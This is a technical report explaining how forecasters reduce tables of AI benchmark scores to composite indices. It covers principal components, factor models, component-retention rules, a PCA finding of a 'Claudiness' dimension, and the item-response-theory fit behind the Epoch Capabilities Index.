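# Dimensionality reduction and composite indices in forecasting AI capability trends

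## From a table of benchmark scores to a single number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, for example a few hundred graduate-level science questions or bugs to fix in real software. Developers and independent evaluators run AI models on benchmarks and publish the results, usually as the percentage of tasks each model gets right. People who forecast AI progress usually combine many of these percentages into one number per model, or a handful, and then extend the trend into the future or use the result to predict something else. Statisticians call the combining step dimensionality reduction. If it produces a single number per model, that number is a composite index. The best-known one for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Combining scores always loses some information, and the choice of method determines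 what is lost.

### The score matrix

The raw material is a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell where somebody ran the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, call it a score matrix. Here is a small invented one, with the oldest model first and scores in percent:

| Model | School maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
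| A | 61 | 24 | 16 |
| B | 95 | 48 | 28 |
| C | 97 | 56 | 44 |
| D | (empty) | 80 | 32 |

Each cell of the score matrix is a model's average result over all the questions in one benchmark. Stanford University's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, starts from a more detailed table in which each column is a single question.

Nobody ran model D on school maths, so that cell is empty. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the term "score matrix completion" for estimating such a cell from the model's results on other tasks and other models' results on the same task. Real data has far more empty cells than full ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks in May 2026 and could fill 4,493 of the 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with few results, which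 left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of cells filled. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which reworks the ECI and adds human test-takers, used a table with only 6% of cells filled, or about six scores per test-taker.

The gaps are not random, because popular models get the popular tests and evaluators stop running old tests before the new models arrive. The Stanford chapter's example is LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grows over time. Older models have results only on the earlier problems, so the position of a gap is some evidence of how capable a model is. In the invented table, D probably has no maths score because everyone expected it to be close to 100. Filling the gap with the column average of 84 would implausibly rank D below B at school maths.

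### Standardised scores, correlation and directions

The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Science has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 20, while coding has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. If we average the two raw scores, D beats C by 56 to 50, but this is because the science scores are more spread out, so a good science result adds more points than a good coding result.

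An analyst can remove the differences in spread by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation. The resulting standardised scores, or z-scores, for models A to D are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 on science, and −1.4, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.2 on coding. C and D now tie at an average of 0.8. The ranking depends on the scale the analyst chooses, and neither ranking is the true one. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (Cook and Forzani, 2009) lists this dependence on scale as one of two old worries about principal components (the directions along which cases differ most). Analysts often have little choice about standardising. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, which starts from 577 models and 50 benchmarks, uses z-scores because the raw scores come in different formats.

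Correlation measures how closely two columns agree. It is the average across models of the product of each model's two standardised scores, and it lies between −1 and 1. For science and coding it is 0.64. Real benchmarks agree about as well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that two benchmarks produce, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Part of that agreement comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, while benchmarks that cover only a narrow window of releases might disagree. High correlations across the whole table are therefore weak evidence about how this year's models differ.

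A direction is a set of weights on the benchmarks, and the weighted sum of a model's standardised scores gives one number for that model. With a weight of one half on science and one half on coding, the four models get −1.4, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If the science weight is negative instead, they get 0, 0, 0.6 and −0.6, which shows how much better each model is at coding than at science, relative to the others. The variance of the averages is 0.82 and that of the differences is 0.18, so the average holds 82% of the variation among models on these two benchmarks. However, it gives C and D the same score.

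### Outcomes and R²

Most forecasters use the table to predict something outside it, which this report calls the outcome. The outcome may be a held-out benchmark, which the forecaster removes from the table and predicts from the remaining columns. It may also be an AI company's revenue or the factor by which AI tools speed up research.

Another common outcome is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly software work, and fits a curve for an AI agent's chance of success against that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the AI runs.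 METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In May 2026 the page still had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Predictions from other scores could fill such gaps.

The usual measure of predictive accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the sum of the predictions' squared errors divided by the sum of squared errors from guessing the mean outcome every time. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) explain in *The out-of-sample R²* that, on the data used for the fit, R² runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for. On new data R² has no lower limit, and a negative value means the forecaster would have done better by guessing the mean.

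In the invented table, R² is much higher on the scores used to fit a line than on held-out scores. A straight line that predicts coding from science has an R² of 0.41 when fitted to all four models. When fitted without D, it predicts a coding score of 59 for D, whose real score is 32. When each model is left out in turn, R² on the held-out scores is about −2.5. Four models is a tiny sample, but the same thing happens in published work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to predict METR's time horizon from one benchmark at a time, fitting on some models and testing on the rest. R² was negative for SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench. SWE-Bench Verified consists of software repairs, so one would have expected it to do well. With so few models in common, the negative sign may have more to do with the sample than with the benchmark.

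### Why forecasters compress

The first reason to combine benchmarks is that they saturate, meaning they no longer separate the leading models. In the invented table, B and C are 16 points apart on coding but only 2 points apart on school maths, where both are close to the maximum score. Epoch AI explains this with the S-shaped curve that links capability to score. The curve is flat near 0% and near 100%, so models of very different capability get almost the same result. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate "within years or even months" of their introduction, so measuring a ten-year trend requires joining several benchmarks end to end.

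The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends a good deal on how saturation is measured. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get g, then compute exp(−g²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. They found high or very high values (0.7 and above) for 29 of 60 language benchmarks, and somewhat more often among old ones, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Applied to just the top two models in the invented table, with 400 questions per benchmark, the formula gives 0.90 for school maths and 0.06 for science. These values follow the paper in using the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, which stops very large test sets from dominating. With the full 400, school maths drops to 0.12, from "very high"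 saturation to "low". When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, the order of the benchmarks held up well but only about a fifth stayed in the same band, so the ranking deserves more trust than the count of 29. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so it cannot distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which all the leading models are stuck at the same low level, which they call stagnation.

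Another reason to use an index is that it can link models that share no test. Two models can be compared directly only if both were scored on the same test, and Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If A had been tested only on school maths, it would share no test with D, but the index could still link them through B and C, which were tested on all three.

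The last reason to use an index is that there are too few models for a regression to find the best weight for each benchmark. This applies even to a forecaster who cares about only one outcome. Of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's results. Even the combined index could draw on only about 26 models with a known time horizon, which is too few for ordinary regression to determine 38 weights.

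Using fewer benchmarks helps less than one might hope. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives the R² that a regression can expect on held-out cases:

expected R² ≈ (nψ − 1) / (n − 1), where ψ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(p + 1) / [(n − p − 1)D*]

Here n is the number of cases, p the number of predictors, and ρ² the share of variance the predictors would explain if one knew the true weights. D* is at most 1 and falls when a few cases lie far from the rest. Take 26 models and the kindest value, D* = 1:

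| Predictors | True share ρ² | Expected R² on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| One index | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 15 separate benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 20 separate benchmarks | 0.80 | −0.08 |

The index contains less information about the outcome but still predicts it much better, because a regression on the index has only one weight to estimate. The problem is probably worse in real tables, because Tipton assumes independent cases and successive models from one developer resemble each other. Ridge regression, which pulls all the weights towards zero, avoids part of the problem. Tipton gives a published study of personality and phone use in which ridge could be expected to beat the mean and ordinary regression could not. The shortage of models is therefore a reason to avoid fitting one free weight per benchmark, but not a reason to ignore the outcome.

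### Three jobs for one number

Forecasters use a single number for three different purposes. One is to describe the scores by reproducing as much of the table as possible from fewer figures. The 82% above measures only how well the number does this. A number that describes the scores well need not correspond to any one ability inside the models. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare a benchmark score to the height of mercury in a thermometer, which people accept as a temperature only because they understand how heat expands mercury. Nobody has that kind of understanding for most benchmarks.

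A number that tracks progress over time has to keep its meaning as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, so that a ten-point gain in one year is comparable with a ten-point gain in another. A fixed average over the three invented benchmarks would fail here even if it described today's models perfectly, because a third of its weight is on a test whose scores have almost stopped changing.

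The third job of the single number is to predict an outcome. Here only its relation to the outcome matters, not how much of the table it reproduces. That relation may well be curved, and Epoch AI cautions that other quantities need not rise linearly with the ECI. The outcome can also be one of the index's own inputs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the 59 inputs to the ECI, so a forecaster who predicts time horizons from the current index is predicting them partly from themselves. This should matter little for a model with dozens of scores, but it could matter a lot for a model with four, the minimum for inclusion.

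Forecasters routinely choose a direction for the first job and then use it for the third, and the central question about all these methods is what happens when they do. Cook and Forzani's other worry about principal components is that analysts compute them from the predictors alone, with no apparent use of the outcome. This practice has a respectable precedent. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, cites early remarks by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who insisted that predictors be chosen without reference to the outcome. A statistician replying to the lecture in *Comment* (2007) recalls rejecting a rival method, partial least squares, largely because it broke that rule, but admits that ordinary variable selection also breaks it without anyone objecting.

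Fisher's rule does protect against overfitting. A direction chosen without looking at the outcomes cannot be fitted to chance patterns in them, which are common with only 26 models. But the direction may have nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose the forecaster wants to predict what share of each model's revenue comes from programmers, and that share depends on how much better the model is at coding than at science. Then C has a large share, D a small one, and A and B fall in between. The average of the two benchmarks captures 82% of the variance in the scores, but its correlation with that share is exactly zero.

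## How principal components and factor models choose what to keep

Forecasters use both principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis. PCA finds the direction along which the models' scores vary most. In the invented table, where science and coding correlate at 0.64, that direction is the plain average of the two standardised scores. Factor analysis starts from the same correlations and often gives similar numbers, but it has a different aim and discards different things.

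### Principal components step by step

Many analysts first transform the percentages, usually with the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of tasks a model gets right. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores respond little to gains in capability. In the invented table, models B and C are 2 points apart on school maths and 16 on coding, but in logits the gaps are nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.70. This undoes some of the effect of saturation, but it also magnifies noise. On a test of 400 questions, the 0.53 gap in school maths would come from only 8 questions.

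The analyst then standardises each column and computes the correlation between every pair. These correlations form the correlation matrix R, a square table with one row and one column per benchmark and 1s on the diagonal. Without standardising, the first component of science and coding has a weight of 0.94 on science and only 0.35 on coding, and it accounts for 89% of the variance instead of 82%. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, recommend standardising when each column could reasonably have used other units. They add that standardised data quite often need more components to reach the same share of the variance.

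Next comes the search for the weights. Write a for the list of weights on p benchmarks. The variance of the weighted sum is a′Ra, which is shorthand for adding up aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ over every pair of benchmarks, including each benchmark with itself. Larger weights would always give a larger variance, so PCA requires the squares of the weights to sum to 1. Under that condition, the weights with the largest variance satisfy

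Ra = λa

A list of weights that solves this equation is an eigenvector of R. The number λ is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the weighted sum. The solution with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component. Each later component, up to the pth, has the largest variance among all weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier components.

For science and coding, weights of 0.71 and 0.71 give an eigenvalue of 1.64, and weights of 0.71 and −0.71 give 0.36. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to p, and a component's share of the variance is λ/p. Here the shares are 82% and 18%, as they were for the average and the difference. The loading of a benchmark on a component is the correlation between the two, which equals the weight times the square root of λ. Both benchmarks have a loading of 0.91 on the first component. Some authors call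 the weights themselves loadings. The signs are arbitrary, because the equation still holds if we multiply every weight by −1, so one program may give the best models the highest values and another may give them the lowest.

Keeping only the first k components gives the closest reconstruction of the table, in squared error, possible with k numbers per model. With one component, models C and D both have reconstructed scores of 0.8 on each benchmark, although their actual standardised scores differ by 1.2 on each.

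### How correlation fixes the size of the first component

Suppose that p benchmarks all correlate with each other at the same positive value r. By symmetry the first component gives them equal weights, and since the squares must sum to 1, each weight is 1/√p. The variance of the weighted sum then has p terms of 1/p from the benchmarks themselves and p(p − 1) terms of r/p from the pairs:

λ₁ = 1 + (p − 1)r, so the first component's share is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p

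Each of the other p − 1 components has weights that sum to zero and a variance of 1 − r, so the eigenvalues add up to p. The first component's share of the total variance equals r + (1 − r)/p, so it approaches r as the number of benchmarks, p, grows.

| Correlation r | 5 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 73% | 71% |

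If every pair in a set of a dozen benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73, the median Epoch AI found, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance. The formula works tolerably well even when the correlations are unequal. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, for which the formula gives a first eigenvalue of 12.5, compared with the 11.70 Kearns found.

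So a large first component adds little information beyond the average correlation. Its signs add little either, because when every correlation is positive, the weights of the first component must all have the same sign. Jolliffe and Cadima show this pattern in nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounted for 78.8% of the variance and was a weighted average of all nine measurements, which they call "overall size". The second accounted for 16.7% and contrasted a tooth's length with its height and width. One probable species stood apart from the other teeth on this second component. The eigenvalue cannot show whether the first component of AI benchmarks reflects a real common ability.

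### The factor model

A principal component is just a sum of scores, so it includes whatever is peculiar to each benchmark. A factor model instead makes a claim about where the scores come from:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one model's standardised scores on the p benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of unobserved factors. Λ is a table of loadings with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. The last term, e, is the part of each score unique to its benchmark. These unique parts are assumed to be uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so any correlation between two benchmarks must come from the factors. van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, point out that this is a causal model, in which the factors produce the scores. PCA involves no assumption that its components produce the scores.

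With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose three benchmarks have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Only one set of positive loadings fits, and it differs from the PCA loadings for the same three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Factor loading | Share of variance unique to it | PCA loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.80 | 36% | 0.88 |
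| Third | 0.70 | 51% | 0.83 |

The factor accounts for 65% of the total variance and the first principal component for 76%. The extra 11 points are variance that the benchmarks do not share, and the PCA loading exceeds the factor loading most for the benchmark that has least in common with the others. When all correlations among p benchmarks equal r, the factor's share is r and the first component's share is larger by (1 − r)/p. At a correlation of 0.7, the gap is 3 points for ten benchmarks and under 1 point for forty. The choice between the two methods therefore matters less for an index built from dozens of strongly correlated tests than for one with few benchmarks or with some that correlate weakly with the rest.

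Kearns describes PCA as a factor model with e set to zero. This amounts to assuming that the wording of one benchmark's instructions, or its rules on answer format, never distorts the scores. A factor model includes such distortions in e. But e also includes any real skill that only one benchmark tests, and how much of e is skill and how much is noise cannot be determined from the scores alone. For data on single questions, where each answer is either right or wrong, Truong and Koyejo give a logistic version, which passes the weighted sum of factors through an S-shaped curve to get the probability of a correct answer.

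People often confuse principal component analysis (PCA) with factor analysis, partly because many software packages offer PCA as an option within their factor analysis routine. Jolliffe (2002), in *Principal Component Analysis*, calls them "quite different techniques" and complains that much of the research on how many components to keep mixes them up.

### Rotation and the names of factors

When a factor model has two or more factors, the data do not determine the loadings. An analyst can turn the axes to any angle, recalculate the loadings, and reproduce exactly the same correlations. Take two maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, with correlations of 0.80 within each pair and 0.48 between the pairs. Both of these solutions fit perfectly:

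| Benchmark | Before rotation: "general" | Before rotation: "maths over coding" | After rotation: "maths" | After rotation: "coding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Maths 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Coding 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Coding 2 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Before rotation, a general factor holds 80% of the shared variance. After a 45-degree rotation, two separate skills hold 50% each, and both descriptions fit the scores equally well. Analysts usually choose the rotation that is easiest to read. The popular varimax method, for example, maximises the variance of the squared loadings, so that each benchmark has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. Other methods also allow the factors to correlate. PCA avoids the ambiguity through the convention that the first component has the largest possible variance, but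 an analyst who rotates the components loses that property. An ordinary regression on all the retained factors gives the same predictions under any rotation, but if a forecaster keeps only the "general" factor, the predictions can depend on which rotation was chosen.

Transforming the scores can affect the results as much as rotating the factors. When Kearns fitted five factors to the raw percentages, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and the next explained 16%. Kearns then fitted the same models and subtasks after a logit transform that also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The logit version also fitted better by the usual rules of thumb, so the dominant factor in the raw data may be partly an artefact of the percentage scale. But rotation can also shift variance between factors, so neither set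 of shares should be given much weight.

The analyst names each factor after looking at the benchmarks with high loadings on it. Kearns discusses a study in which Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to the results of 29 language models and called them "language modeling", "reasoning" and "comprehension". The reasoning factor included BBQ, a test of social bias, while the comprehension factor included bAbI and Dyck, which the researchers had themselves labelled as tests of deductive reasoning. The names are reasonable, but another analyst could have chosen different ones from the same loadings. Jolliffe warns that a PCA may have no single correct interpretation either.

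### Rules for how many to keep

Since p benchmarks give p components, an analyst has to decide how many to keep. A simple method is to keep enough to explain a fixed share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off.

The most widely used rule, often called the Kaiser criterion, keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1. The reasoning is that a standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 captures less variance than a single benchmark. According to van der Eijk and Rose, methodologists almost unanimously reject the rule, but people still use it because it is the default in popular software and spares them a judgement call. The rule tends to keep too many components because chance correlations in a finite sample push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the benchmarks have nothing in common.

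A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst looks for the bend where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. People often mistakenly keep the component at the bend as well. A plot may have two bends or none, so careful analysts can disagree about how many components to keep.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off of 1 with a simulation. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst keeps the first real component if its eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue of the random tables, then compares the second eigenvalue with the average second eigenvalue, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, which compares such methods on simulated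 data, describes this procedure and uses 100 random tables. A stricter version uses the 95th percentile instead of the average.

In parallel analysis, the number of components kept depends partly on the number of models, because the threshold for keeping a component is much higher when there are few models. With 19 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue from random data averages about 1.1 for 4,395 models and about 2.4 for 50. Kearns kept five factors by this method, but the same correlations would probably have supported fewer with 50 models.

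Cross-validation can be used to choose the number of components that best predicts hidden scores. The analyst hides some cells of the score matrix, estimates them with one component, then with two, and so on, and picks the number with the smallest error. Hiding only whole models is not enough. If the analyst computes a new model's components from all of its scores and then reconstructs those same scores, each extra component brings the reconstruction closer, so the error is always smallest when every component is kept.

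These methods can find more dimensions than the data contain. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of survey answers that all reflected a single underlying attitude. The eigenvalue rule very often found more than one dimension. Parallel analysis did better, but when it used ordinary correlations, it still had a high risk of finding too many dimensions with more than eight questions. Formal tests of fit rejected the true one-factor model in the great majority of cases. One cause was that some questions attracted mostly agreement and others mostly disagreement, which produced a spurious "difficulty factor". Something similar could easily happen with benchmarks, even though they are not five-point survey questions. Most models score near the top of a nearly saturated test and near the bottom of a very hard one, so a second component may only separate easy tests from hard ones.

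### An unrelated eleventh benchmark

Now take ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, and add one that correlates with none of them. The ten give an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 and nine eigenvalues of 0.3. The newcomer forms a component by itself, with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The total is 11, as it must be. Most of the rules drop the new benchmark:

| Rule | Is the unrelated benchmark kept? |
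|---|---|
| Eigenvalue above 1 | No, it falls exactly on the cut-off |
| Eigenvalue above 0.7, a looser variant | Yes |
| 70% of the variance | Yes, because the first component has only 66% |
| Scree plot | No, the main bend is at the second component |
| Parallel analysis | No, the second random eigenvalue is about 1.6 with 50 models |
| Cross-validation | No, the other ten cannot predict its hidden cells |

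Van der Eijk and Rose state the Kaiser criterion as "1 or more", which would keep the unrelated benchmark's component because its eigenvalue is exactly 1. If the benchmark correlated at 0.1 with each of the other ten, its component would have an eigenvalue of 0.98 and be dropped under either wording. A one-factor model would give the unrelated benchmark a loading of zero and assign all its variance to e.

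None of the rules uses data on outcomes. The eleventh benchmark might be a useless test with random scores, or it might be the only test of the skill that customers pay for. The correlation matrix is the same in both cases, so each rule gives the same result. Even the rules that keep the benchmark do so because of its variance.

Adding a second benchmark for the same skill can change whether these methods keep it, even though the skill is no more important than before. Suppose evaluators publish a twelfth benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with the eleventh and not at all with the other ten. The pair then has an eigenvalue of 1.7, which easily passes the Kaiser criterion and, with 50 models, would be close to the threshold in parallel analysis.

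### Epoch AI's PCA and "Claudiness"

For *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late-2025 Epoch AI post, Greg Burnham ran a PCA on the scores behind the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. Burnham kept the benchmarks created in 2023 or later and the models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, Burnham used its best score on each benchmark. After a logit transform, Burnham filled the gaps by nearest-neighbour imputation, averaging over the five most similar models and giving closer matches more weight.

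The first component held about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even, and Burnham calls it "general capability". Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance, and the remaining ones were no larger than noise would produce. Twelve benchmarks make up about 80% of the squared weights in the first component:

| Weight on the first component | Benchmarks |
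|---|---|
| 0.28 to 0.30 | GPQA Diamond, Aider polyglot, OTIS Mock AIME |
| 0.25 to 0.27 | LiveBench, SimpleBench, Balrog, WeirdML, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
| 0.22 to 0.24 | CadEval, SWE-bench Verified, GSO-Bench |
| 0.19 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |

Seven benchmarks make up a similar share of the second, here in order from the most positive weight to the most negative:

| Benchmark | Weight on the second component |
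|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

On the second component, the positive weights belong to tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as doing office work, operating a desktop computer or running a factory in a video game. The negative weights belong to two tests of vision and one of very hard mathematics. Burnham first read it as being good at acting as an agent but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. A colleague looked at it and said "it's Claude", after the models made by the company Anthropic. The models at the two ends bear this out:

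| Most "Claude-y" | Least "Claude-y" |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) | GPT-5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | GPT-4o-mini |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o (November 2024) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
| Claude Opus 4 | o4-mini |

All five models at the bottom come from OpenAI. They include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, as one would expect of a component uncorrelated with general capability. Because the signs are arbitrary, Burnham could have flipped them and named the component after OpenAI. The same numbers support an interpretation based on the benchmarks or one based on the models. Burnham takes the pattern as a sign that Anthropic chose to focus on agentic coding, but concedes that the component is not very statistically significant.

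The first component's share of the variance, at half, is lower than the formula would suggest given Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73. With 20 to 30 equally correlated benchmarks, a 50% share implies an average correlation a little under 0.5. The two correlations do not contradict each other, because they come from different selections of benchmarks and models and the higher one uses ranks, but they show how much results can depend on the analyst's choices. Burnham's description of the method also does not mention standardising after the logit transform. Without it, the benchmarks with the widest spread of logits would have had more weight.

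Imputing missing scores can raise or lower the first component's share of the variance. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and half the models, picked at random, have no score on one of them. If the analyst fills the gaps with the column average, the correlation in the completed table drops to 0.49. If the analyst fills them with predictions from the other benchmark, it rises to 0.81, because the predicted scores lie exactly on a line, without the scatter of real ones. With ten benchmarks, the first component would hold 54% of the variance if every pair correlated at 0.49, and 83% if every pair correlated at 0.81. Nearest-neighbour imputation is closer to the second method, so it probably makes the first component look stronger than it is.

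Imputation may also strengthen the second component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, a missing score for one of them is filled with an average of the others' scores, which makes the Claude models look more alike. The filled cells affect the parallel analysis too. Imputation creates correlations even in pure noise, so a fair test would remove the same cells from the random tables and fill them in the same way. Burnham describes the comparison data only as random data of the same shape. If those tables had no missing cells to begin with, the threshold for keeping "Claudiness" was too low, and a borderline component might not pass the correct one.

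The choice of models matters because the first component depends on how much they differ in overall capability. Suppose that general capability accounts for 70% of the variance on each of ten benchmarks, so that the benchmarks correlate at 0.7 and the first component explains 73% of the total variance. If the analyst keeps only models from a shorter period, and this cuts the variance in general capability to a fifth of its previous value, the correlations fall to 0.32 and the first component's share to 39%, even though the benchmarks are the same. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover very unequal periods. Its METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench has only models released since December 2024. The requirement of eight scores also favours models that many evaluators tested. And because Burnham took the best score across reasoning settings separately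 for each benchmark, a row can show a combination of results that no single setting achieved.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters most for the second component. Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make the available tests an unrepresentative sample of what could be measured. Most of the large weights in the first component belong to tests of science, mathematics, coding or reasoning puzzles. Three of the four largest weights in the second belong to The Agent Company, OSUniverse and OSWorld, which all involve using a computer to do office or desktop work. If the data had included only one of these three, it would have been much like the unrelated eleventh benchmark, and Claudiness might have gone unnoticed.

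## How the Epoch Capabilities Index and other composites weight benchmarks

Epoch AI calculates the ECI by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and finding, for each model, the capability that best matches all of its scores. The ECI is therefore not a principal component, although Burnham's PCA used the scores behind it. The benchmark weights follow from the curves rather than from a list someone chose, and they differ from one model to the next.

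### One curve per benchmark

The approach comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, where models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

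| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

This is the logistic version of the one-factor model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and the slope corresponds to the loading. Ho and colleagues, whose paper introduced the method, interpret the slope as measuring how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few ECI points. If difficulty varies widely, the curve is shallower. But a curve can also be shallow because scores on the benchmark correlate weakly with scores on the others. A test with random results would get a slope close to zero, and so would a valid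 test of an unrelated skill.

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model can do. They assumed otherwise to find out whether the simplest version would give useful results.

### Linking models that share no test

If model A in the invented table had taken only school maths, the fit would have to link it to D through B and C. Assume for the moment that every slope is 1, so that a gap of one logit between two models is a gap of one unit of capability. On school maths, B is 2.5 logits above A. On science, D is 1.5 above B. D should therefore be about 4.0 above A. There are three other routes from A to D:

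| Route from A to D | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Maths to B, then science to D | 4.0 |
| Maths to C, then science to D | 4.2 |
| Maths to B, then coding to D | 2.7 |
| Maths to C, then coding to D | 2.5 |

The routes through coding give much smaller gaps because D is weak at coding. Since each model has only one capability value, the fitted gap is a compromise between the routes. All four routes also depend on the slope of school maths, A's only test. If that slope were 2 instead of 1, A would be half as far below B, and the mistake could not be detected from A's own data.

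Real data has many more links, but also many more unknowns. The original paper estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown.

### Origin, unit and anchors

If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the expected scores stay the same, because only the difference C − D matters. They also stay the same if we divide every capability and difficulty by 10 and multiply every slope by 10. The origin and the unit are therefore free choices, and the analyst has to make both before anyone can interpret the numbers.

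Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 in its high setting scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. The published ECI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Judging by the paper's figures, one unit on the first scale is about 24 ECI points, which would put the original GPT-4 (1.60) at about 125 and o3 (2.51) at about 147. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

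Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has a margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Fixing the anchors can also change the score of a model whose own data has not changed. Suppose new scores widen the gap between the two anchors by 5% on the underlying scale, while every other model keeps the same distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The anchors' scores stay the same, so a model at 165 drops to 163.3. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that values may shift slightly in this way, since each update refits everything together.

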